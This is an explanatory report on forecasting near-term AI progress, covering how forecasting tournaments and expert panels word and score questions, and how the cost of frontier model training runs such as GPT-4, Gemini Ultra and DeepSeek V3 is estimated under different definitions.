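# Forecasting near-term AI progress: training-run spending, capability milestones and the forecasters' record

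## How near-term AI forecasts are made and scored

Near-term AI forecasters predict, with numbers and dates, what artificial intelligence will do and what it will cost, from a few months to about five years ahead. They estimate how much a developer will spend on its largest training run (the continuous process of fitting a model's parameters to data), how many arithmetic operations that run will take, what score the best model will reach on a given test, or whether a specific achievement will come before a specific date. Their methods come largely from the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the early 2010s. Several organisations have applied these methods to AI since about 2019, and enough of their questions now have answers to compare the forecasts with what happened.

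How good the forecasters look in that comparison depends partly on choices made beforehand about how to word the questions, whom to ask and which scoring formula to use.

### What makes a forecasting question

A usable forecasting question needs a quantity, a deadline and a source that settles it. "Will AI get much better at mathematics soon?" has none of these. "What will be the highest accuracy of any AI model on FrontierMath by the end of 2030?" has a quantity and a deadline, and its fine print names whose published results count. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a common scoring method. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.) Forecasters call the official settling of a question its resolution, and the fine print its resolution criteria. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that ambiguous criteria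 let two people with opposed views each claim to have been right, so nobody learns which of them to listen to next time. Early surveys of AI researchers mostly aimed to measure the range of opinion, and did not include questions that anyone could settle.

For the FrontierMath question, forecasters estimate a value on a fixed date. For other questions, they estimate when a specified event will happen. In a 2022 tournament, for instance, participants estimated the year in which an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for secondary-school students. A yes-or-no question specifies both the event and the deadline, such as whether OpenAI will raise its official rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium by the end of 2025.

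Forecasts in one of these forms can be partly converted into another. A forecaster who spreads probability over the possible years of an Olympiad gold medal, with 30% of it before 2026, has in effect answered 30% to the question "Will it happen before 2026?". But the forms provide different evidence once the outcome is known. The answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't show how close the event came to happening, whereas a question about a value shows the size of the error. With questions about dates, if some events are still outstanding, the ones that have resolved are the ones that came early. Scoring only the resolved dates will therefore tend to suggest that forecasters predicted dates that were too late, even if they were right on average.

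For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster states a probability. For a quantity, most organisers ask for percentiles. The 25th percentile, for example, is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. A "median forecast" can mean either the 50th percentile of one person's distribution or the middle value of a group's answers. Published figures usually combine the two by taking the middle value of the forecasters' 50th percentiles.

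The spread of a forecast can also mean two things: how much experts disagree, or how unsure an individual expert is. Experts were asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, and the median expert said 18%. A quarter of the experts gave a median estimate of 9% or lower and a quarter gave 30% or higher, a range that measures disagreement between people. The median expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, a range that measures one person's doubt. Murphy and colleagues pooled all the individual distributions and found that 53% of the variance was within forecasters and 47% was between them. The two ranges are nearly the same here, but they can differ. A chart that shows only the spread of the experts' central estimates can leave out about half of the uncertainty.

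Even a well-written question can be hard to resolve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, describes several such cases in its analysis of a survey about the year 2025. One question asked about OpenAI's rating of its models' powers of persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category from its risk framework in April 2025 and the question ended without an answer. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, the final figure came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Newer models from other companies might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, so a question about the "best score" can only be resolved using the best published score. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, Epoch AI first gave the year's best result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%.

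Deadlines can affect a forecast's score just as much. In a contest on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, a paper with a far higher score than any before it appeared on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Had it appeared a day later, the large forecasting error would have been much smaller. Sometimes the benchmark itself changes. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Its maintainers keep changing the problems, so a system that scores 33% on one quarter's set may not score 33% on the next.

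### The main exercises

The oldest large exercise dates from 2019, when Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, commissioned forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities and build a public record. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counts 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The questions covered the best scores on benchmarks, the performance of computing hardware, the number of new papers in various branches of machine learning, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. The tournament offered prize money, and each question in his analysis drew between 25 and 100 forecasters. Prieto doubts that all the questions tracked AI progress. Some of the hardware questions used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly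 run numerical simulations and sometimes have no graphics processors. A six-month count of new papers may reflect conference deadlines more than growth.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a smaller contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays practised forecasters according to their accuracy. They forecast the best score as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks: MATH; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects; a test of image recognition on deliberately distorted pictures; and a test of video recognition. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payouts for later years, and the contest also included two questions about computing power. Hypermind's software capped how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, and Eli Lifland, who took part, noted at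 the time that the cap was too low for his view of MMLU. The cap may therefore have caused some of the overconfidence in the contest, but it does not explain why Lifland's MATH forecast missed badly.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, had a much wider scope. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were domain experts. One group had 80 members and the other 89, but published accounts disagree on which was which. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Most had placed in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the IARPA contest, and the rest had done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The domain experts specialized in nuclear weapons, climate, pandemics or AI, so well under 80 of them worked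 on AI.

Participants in the XPT first forecast alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, which the organisers later merged for a second round of debate and revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasive argument, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* calls the XPT a team-based competition with monetary prizes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially moved the other.

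Most of the XPT's questions are about outcomes decades away. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. (Some accounts give 59 questions in all, presumably because they count a question with several deadlines once.) The 38 include questions on hydrogen prices and carbon capture as well as AI, so the tournament provides less evidence on AI than its size suggests.

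AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends to a general audience, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Respondents came mainly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four in five of those had five years or less. A few respondents had serious forecasting records. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

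The survey had five questions on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's risk ratings, one on the combined revenue of three AI companies and one on public concern. The form showed the current value of each quantity, which helps respondents but also anchors their forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best known score on SWE-bench Verified, a test on real software bugs, rose from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the displayed numbers only some weeks after the launch, so two people could answer the same question after seeing quite different values.

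The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most elaborate of the five exercises and the only one that surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in June 2025. Its first three surveys included 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The surveys are roughly monthly and have five or six questions each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the tenth, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026.

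Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and for well-argued written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and saw no meaningful change in the results. This suggests that the imbalance in the traits they measured did not skew the results, but people who agree to forecast AI every month may still differ from their colleagues in some other way.

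LEAP answers are also easy to misread. Some of the questions have no outside source to settle them, so the panel itself will judge the outcome. In one, forecasters estimated what share of LEAP panellists would say in December 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It reworded its summary after readers objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability, just as a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote does not have a 55% chance of winning. Its researchers also dropped an early question about AI in school lessons because too many respondents had misunderstood it.

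### Scoring a probability

The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident but wrong one scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters in geopolitical tournaments and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

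The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. Absolute error is not a proper rule, because someone who believed 30% would minimise the expected error by stating 0%. Murphy and colleagues tie LEAP's accuracy prizes to proper rules because these reward honest forecasts, and cite earlier work in which such payments made forecasts more accurate.

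The log score is proper too. In its negative form, where lower is again better, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two rules part company over surprises. Take two forecasters who give 2% and 9% to the same event:

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it does not |
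|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 9% | 0.828 | 2.41 | 0.0081 | 0.09 |

If the event happens, both forecasters score very badly on the Brier score, and the gap between them is 0.13. On the log score the gap is 1.50. The Brier score has a maximum of 1, and bad forecasts near that maximum get similar scores. A third forecaster who had said 0.1% would score 0.998, barely worse than the one who said 2%. The log score has no upper limit, so the third forecaster would score 6.91 and anyone who had said 0% would score infinity. Much of the argument about AI forecasts concerns events to which most people gave a few per cent, so the choice of rule can determine how large the difference between two groups appears.

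One such event is not enough to show that the 9% forecaster is better, because the 2% forecaster scores slightly better each time an event of this kind fails to happen. About twenty non-events offset one event on the log score, and about seventeen do on the Brier score. Comparing the two forecasters fairly requires a long run of similar questions, which no AI forecasting exercise has yet had.

Some questions are also harder than others, so average scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. Metaculus addresses this with its peer score, which takes the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome, subtracts the average of the same figure for everyone else on that question, and multiplies by 100. Participants' scores add up to zero, so an average performance earns 0. If only the 9% forecaster and the 2% forecaster took part and the event happened, the first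 would score about +150 and the second about −150. The site's community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, averages 12.9. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the outcome about 1.14 times the probability that the typical competitor did. The community prediction has scored well enough to place in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

Peer scores compare forecasters with one another, so they don't show whether anyone did well. If every participant had given 2% to an event that happened, all would score 0 despite having forecast badly. The older absolute scores are more useful for judging how far to trust AI forecasts in general.

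The timing of a forecast matters under any of these rules, because it is much easier to forecast an outcome a week before the deadline than two years before. The ordinary peer score averages over the whole time a question is open, while the "spot" version uses only the forecasts in place at one moment. Prieto scored the Metaculus tournament on the forecasts in place when each question closed to new entries.

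### Calibration

Scores combine several qualities of a forecaster's predictions, while calibration measures only one. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given 10% about 10%, and so on. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about the individual questions. About 70% of the questions on the main Metaculus page resolve "No", so somebody who answered 30% to every one of them would be almost perfectly calibrated. That person would still get a poor Brier score, averaging 0.21, which is hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

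The other problem is small samples. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty independent events, fourteen should happen on average, but anything from ten to eighteen is within normal chance variation. Questions about AI are rarely independent. One strong new model can settle half a dozen benchmark questions in the same direction within a week, so twenty such questions may provide only as much information as five independent ones. Metaculus gives some tournament questions less weight when it suspects they are correlated.

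A similar test works for forecasts of quantities. After a question resolves, one can look up the percentile of the forecaster's distribution at which the true value fell. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch near the top, the forecasts were too low. If they bunch at both ends, the distributions were too narrow. Prieto applied this test to the 2019 tournament, after flipping the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress. The percentiles for all questions together looked evenly spread, with no sign of bias, but splitting the questions by subject showed that errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. Progress on benchmarks had outrun the forecasts, while progress on hardware and paper counts had fallen short of them.

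### Scoring a whole distribution

For quantities, the log score uses the forecaster's probability density at the true value. Prieto reports it relative to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range, so zero means no better than chance and, in this version, higher is better. The score gives no credit for near misses, so a narrow distribution that ends just short of the outcome scores as badly as one that ends far from it.

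The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does give such credit. It treats a question about a value as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for every possible threshold, such as whether the score will be at most 50% or at most 51%, and adds up the Brier scores for all of them. The CRPS is the integral of (F(x) − H(x))² over all x, where F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be x or less, and H(x) is 0 below the true value and 1 from there upwards. The result is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If a forecaster names a single number with certainty, the CRPS equals the distance between that number and the outcome.

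Suppose one forecaster predicts a benchmark score of exactly 60%, and another spreads probability evenly between 40% and 80%. If the true score is 70%, the first forecaster has a CRPS of 10 points and the second 5.8. Both had the same central guess, but the second does better because that forecast allowed for uncertainty. If the true score is 95%, the figures are 35 and 28.3. Under the log score, both would then get an infinite penalty because they gave the region around 95% no probability. Platforms have to guard against such penalties, and Metaculus rejects numeric forecasts that put little or no probability inside a question's stated range.

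Where forecasters give only a few percentiles, as in LEAP, organisers can score each percentile separately. The usual rule multiplies the size of the miss by a weight that depends on its direction. If a forecaster gives a 75th percentile of 60, the penalty is 0.75 × 20, or 15, when the outcome is 80, and 0.25 × 20, or 5, when it is 40. A 75th percentile that is too low is penalised three times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the forecaster does best by naming a value that the outcome really has a 75% chance of staying below. Averaged over every percentile from 0 to 100, this penalty is exactly half the CRPS.

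### Baselines, and errors as factors

A score of 5.8 points means little without a baseline, and two simple ones require no expertise. The no-change baseline is the forecast that a quantity will stay at its present value or, for a yes-or-no question, that the event will not happen. Trend extrapolation is the forecast that the quantity will keep growing at its past rate. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both as algorithms on the resolved XPT questions, and individual forecasters failed to beat either.

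Trend extrapolation requires judgment, because someone has to choose the trend. If a quantity went from 10 to 20 over the past year, a straight line gives 30 for next year and a constant growth rate gives 40. A longer history might give another figure. Epoch AI found that many AI Digest respondents wrote that they had extrapolated without saying from which data, and that on RE-Bench their various extrapolations led to different forecasts. When someone reports that forecasters did worse than the trend, it is fair to ask which trend they mean and whether anyone chose it before the outcome was known.

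Much of what AI forecasters predict, such as spending, computing power and revenue, grows by multiplication, so forecast errors are better measured as ratios than as differences. If the outcome is 200, forecasts of 50 and 800 are both wrong by a factor of four, or two doublings, in opposite directions. But the high forecast looks four times as bad as the low one if the error is measured as a difference (600 against 150) or as a percentage (300% against 75%). The error in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the outcome to the forecast.

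The same logic applies to combining forecasts. The ordinary average of 50 and 800 is 425, more than twice the true value, because the larger number dominates. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 200. With more than a handful of forecasters, the median largely avoids this problem, which is one reason nearly all of these exercises report medians.

A forecast's error can also be converted from a factor into time, and a large factor can be a modest error in time when the quantity grows quickly. A forecast that is too low by a factor of four is one year behind if the quantity doubles every six months, but four years behind if it doubles every two years.

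Benchmark scores need different treatment because they cannot exceed 100%. If a forecaster predicts 90% and the model scores 95%, the ratio is only 1.06, even though the model made half as many mistakes as predicted. Forecast errors for scores are usually measured in percentage points, which works well enough in the middle of the range but understates the error near the top.

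## What the cost of a training run includes and how it is estimated

Published figures for the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, range from $40 million to $800 million. Both numbers come from the same paper, but they measure different things. The $40 million covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final training run, while the $800 million is what the hardware cost to buy. "Training cost" has at least two other common meanings: the price of renting the same chips for the final run, and the cost of the whole project, including staff, experiments and failed runs. A forecaster who assumes a different meaning from the one a question uses can be wrong by a factor of ten, even if they haven't misjudged anything about AI.

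### The rental-price formula

The simplest estimate treats the developer as a customer who rents every chip by the hour:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up a training run. The part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

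An Nvidia A100 chip can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 35% utilisation it performs about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ an hour, so a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 51 million chip-hours, or 85 days on 25,000 chips. The run would cost $51 million at $1 per chip-hour and $102 million at $2. For comparison, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual compendium of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

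Of the four inputs, only the peak speed is reliably public, since manufacturers print it on a data sheet, but the estimator also has to know which number format the developer used. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak for Nvidia's H800 chip of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ in an 8-bit format. Using the 8-bit figure cuts the estimated cost by about a third. Cloud companies publish rental prices, but large developers negotiate their own in private contracts. Utilisation is a guess unless the developer reports it. The FLOP count is public for some open models, but outsiders have to guess it for nearly all closed ones. If a developer publishes its total chip-hours, the estimator no longer needs the FLOP count or the utilisation, only the price per chip-hour.

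Uncertainty about utilisation and chip prices compounds, so estimates of a run's cost can vary widely. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H800s would cost between $24 million (at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour) and $112 million (at 15% and $3.00).

Even for a fairly open model, the cost estimate depends heavily on the hourly price assumed for chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 405 billion parameters, or about 29 million hours on H100 chips at 35% utilisation. Stanford HAI estimates the cost at $170 million, which implies close to $6 an hour. At Denain and Wu's prices, the same hours would cost $44 million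 to $88 million. Part of that gap is probably due to prices from different dates, because the Stanford method uses a cloud price from around the time of a model's release.

### Amortised cost

Leading developers usually own their chips or have private deals for them, so public rental prices tend to overstate what they pay. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, therefore built an estimate from the hardware up. They start with the purchase price of a chip and add its share of the server and the network equipment. They then assume that the hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with 72% of its value after one year. The amortised cost of a run is the value that the chips lose while it lasts, plus electricity. For the hardware part, they use an approximation:

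amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10.

If a 90-day run begins two years after its chips came on the market, the chips are worth 52% of their purchase price at the start. They lose about 8% of that value over the 90 days, so the run uses up roughly 4% of the cluster's purchase price. The same run on brand-new chips would use up 8%. GPT-4's $40 million cost, which includes electricity, is 5% of its cluster's $800 million purchase price.

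Amortised cost is more useful for working out whether a model can earn back what was spent on it, because the developer still has the chips after the run. The purchase price of the chips shows how much money a company must raise before it can attempt such a run.

The depreciation rate is an assumption too. Cottier and colleagues based it on the trend in chip performance per dollar at 32-bit precision, and noted that one-time gains from lower-precision formats would speed up depreciation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, shows performance per dollar rising 49% a year since 2023. If chips depreciated at that rate, the amortised hardware cost of a run on new chips would be about a fifth higher than at the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed. Their estimates leave out data-centre buildings, loan interest and the cost of acquiring training data.

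### Why the GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra figures differ

Stanford HAI worked with Epoch AI on its estimates, and most of Cottier's team work at Epoch AI. Their figures for the final runs of two well-known 2023 models are nonetheless far apart:

| Basis | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million | $30 million |
| Cloud rental prices (Stanford HAI) | $79 million | $192 million |

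Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as amortised estimates, and the two estimates for GPT-4 differ by the same factor. Rental prices are higher because a cloud provider has to recover the cost of buildings and idle machines and make a profit, none of which is in the amortised figure.

Another reason Gemini Ultra's two cost estimates differ by a factor of more than six is that Google trained the model on its own TPU chips, which have no purchase price because Google rents them out but does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated a TPU's value in two ways and used the geometric mean. They consider the manufacturing cost a low estimate because it omits the expense of designing the chip, and the market price of comparable chips a high estimate because it includes the seller's markup. Their $30 million figure is thus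 an attempt to estimate what the run cost Google, while the $192 million figure is closer to what Google would have charged someone else.

The choice of method even changes which model was more expensive. GPT-4 cost a third more than Gemini Ultra on the amortised basis, but less than half as much at rental prices.

### Staff, experiments and failed runs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. That is above both estimates in the table, perhaps because his figure includes more than they do. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole development process for GPT-4 and three other models. They assumed that, with experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning included, development used 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. On that basis, they estimated GPT-4's amortised hardware cost at $90 million.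 Across the four models, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total cost, research staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. If GPT-4's hardware share was in that range, the whole project cost between $140 million and $190 million.

Staff costs are the least certain part. Cottier's team started from the number of contributors each developer listed, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on it, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. Typical pay, including company shares, was $330,000 a year, with a range of $210,000 to $690,000.

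Newer evidence covers whole companies. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took up 9.6% of that. For two smaller Chinese developers, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, final runs took up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. All three percentages have wide error bars.

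These shares imply a higher multiplier than the earlier figure of at most 4 because they cover more spending. A company's research budget includes basic research and models that it never releases, and Cottier and colleagues did not assign those costs to any single model. The company-wide shares are the better guide to what it costs to stay at the frontier. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 made up only about a tenth of its computing bill, which does not include salaries.

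### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues measured cost growth across 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of the same work, gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Rental-price cost and purchase cost both grew 2.5-fold a year. The methods can agree on growth while differing sixfold on Gemini Ultra, because multiplying every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

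The methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. When the team left out models that ran on TPUs, the growth rate rose to about 3.0-fold a year. The interval also covers a wide range of outcomes. Over four years, 2.0-fold annual growth multiplies the cost by 16, while 2.9-fold growth multiplies it by 71.

Other estimates from Epoch AI are mostly higher. The older *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used data from 2009 to mid-2022 and estimated that the computing cost of the final run alone grew 3.1-fold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude). The rate for the largest models in Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024) works out at 2.8-fold a year. The current dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year but gives no interval. Its other figures imply roughly the same rate, since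 fivefold growth in training compute divided by a 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar is about 3.4.

The cost of the most expensive known run has grown more slowly. Dror Poleg, who charts the running maximum of the cost estimates in Epoch AI's database, finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have meant a rise of about 65-fold. Some of the difference comes from the starting point, because GPT-4 had the highest amortised cost of any model that Cottier's team examined, and a trend measured from a peak looks flatter. Some of it may come from missing data, because the database has cost estimates for only a subset of models. A tenfold rise from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $400 million, which is best treated as a minimum for the most expensive run so far.

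Hardware purchase prices for the leading AI supercomputers also rose more slowly in a newer dataset, by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019 to 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). The paper gives two reasons why this is below the 2.4-fold annual growth in the hardware and energy cost of training runs. One is that training runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, so each run uses up more of the hardware's value. That alone would explain the gap, since 1.9 × 1.4 is 2.7. The other is rising staff costs, but these can't contribute to the gap because the 2.4 figure excludes them.

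### Cases that strain the definitions

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 with a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure is plausible as a rental price for the final run. At $2 per chip-hour, $6 million pays for 3 million chip-hours. In that time, H800 chips at 35% utilisation would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a fifth of the computation in the worked example. Stanford HAI describes V3 as needing far less computing than many leading models.

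Stanford HAI also notes that critics dispute the figure, on the ground that salaries, capital spending and research would make the true development cost much higher. It cites a press report that put DeepSeek's hardware spending at up to $500 million. The critics are right about the cost of developing V3, but that doesn't make $6 million a wrong answer to the narrower question. The mistake is to compare it with a figure on another basis, such as Altman's $100 million. At rental prices, GPT-4 cost about 13 times as much as V3 and Llama 3.1-405B about 28 times as much. On hardware purchases, the comparison is up to $500 million against $800 million, and most of DeepSeek's apparent advantage disappears. (Even this is loose, since DeepSeek's hardware presumably did more than train V3.)

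Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because it uses chips less efficiently and estimates of how much less vary widely. Since the first "reasoning" models of late 2024, developers have often followed pre-training, the main phase of training, with a long phase in which the model attempts problems and the training process reinforces whatever worked. Much of the computing in this phase goes into generating the attempts, which lowers utilisation. Denain and Wu put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text and at 1% to 10% in their appendix. If half of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the worked example ran at 10% utilisation instead of 35%, the run would need about 114 million chip-hours instead of 51 million, and the same number of operations would cost more than twice as much.

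It is also unclear where such a run begins. When a developer improves an existing model through months of reinforcement learning, the cost could cover only the new phase or also include the original pre-training. Cottier and colleagues excluded fine-tuned versions of models already on their list, to avoid counting the same cost twice. Denain and Wu include every phase but count a shared base model only once. Both rules work for adding up totals, but neither gives a clear cost for one of several models that share a base, which is needed to identify the most expensive training run.

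Newer models do not always cost more to train. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Anyone who settled a question about the year's largest training run by looking up OpenAI's latest flagship would probably have picked the wrong model. A smaller final run also does not mean that OpenAI cut its spending, since most of its research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

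For many closed models, almost none of the formula's inputs are public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing dataset sizes, parameter counts and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Epoch AI can sometimes estimate the compute from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design and the amount of data. Otherwise, it can infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. A cost estimate based on benchmark scores is not evidence about whether higher spending improves performance, because it was calculated from performance. Some closed models released in 2026 have no public estimate, so any list of the most expensive training runs may omit the most expensive one.

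### How two forecasting questions define it

Question 46 of the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, asked how much would be "spent on compute in the largest AI experiment" by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Metaculus question 17418, *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023), asks for a figure in millions of dollars for each of several years. The two questions could have different correct answers even if everyone agreed on the facts, though they sound interchangeable.

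The XPT question counts only computing costs, not salaries. The title of the Metaculus question uses only the word "expensive", which could include staff. The XPT question also asks about the largest experiment, which need not be the most expensive one. A company with cheap in-house chips could spend less on the year's largest experiment than a rival spent on a smaller one. The deadlines also differ. "By the end of 2024" covers everything up to that date, so the answer can never fall from one deadline to the next, whereas an answer for each separate year can. Such a fall is a realistic possibility if GPT-5 was typical of its year.

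Cost estimates also depend on whether they include secret runs. The XPT question does not require the experiment to be public, and a panel of experts decides if there is no authoritative source. Some participants still argued for low forecasts because the most expensive experiments might stay secret, though under those rules secrecy should have made no difference. The effect of including unreleased models could be large. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT forecasts with a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had forecast the same kind of spending. Cotra guessed at the time that the largest unreleased or proprietary run was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. She also expected a delay between the end of a record run and its publication, and said her forecasts referred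 to the date the run ended. With costs growing 2.4-fold a year, a six-month delay changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

The costing method can matter even more. If only GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are considered, the most expensive run of 2023 was GPT-4 at $40 million by amortised cost, or Gemini Ultra at $192 million by rental prices. Counting the purchase of the hardware raises the figure to at least $800 million. Metaculus resolved the first part of its question at $178 million. That is close to Stanford HAI's rental-price figures for Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B and several times the amortised estimates, so the resolution probably used something like rental prices. A forecaster who had answered $40 million, meaning amortised cost, would have scored badly.

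Two questions on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, have different rules for what counts as a billion-dollar training run. *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* counts hardware, electricity, personnel and data acquisition, if the spending is new and for that model. *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute* counts only computing, and requires either an announcement or a reliable outside calculation. A run with $800 million of computing and $300 million of staff and data would qualify under the first question's rules but not the second's. A run with $1.2 billion of computing would not count under the second if its developer kept it secret.

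## Forecasts of training-run spending and what was spent

The fairest way to check most forecasts of training-run spending is to price the runs at what the chips would rent for. Ajeya Cotra based her much-discussed 2020 forecast on the hourly rent of a chip. Participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, started from figures such as $4.6 million for GPT-3, which covers only computing. At rental prices, the most expensive known run up to the end of 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Stanford HAI estimates cost $192 million.

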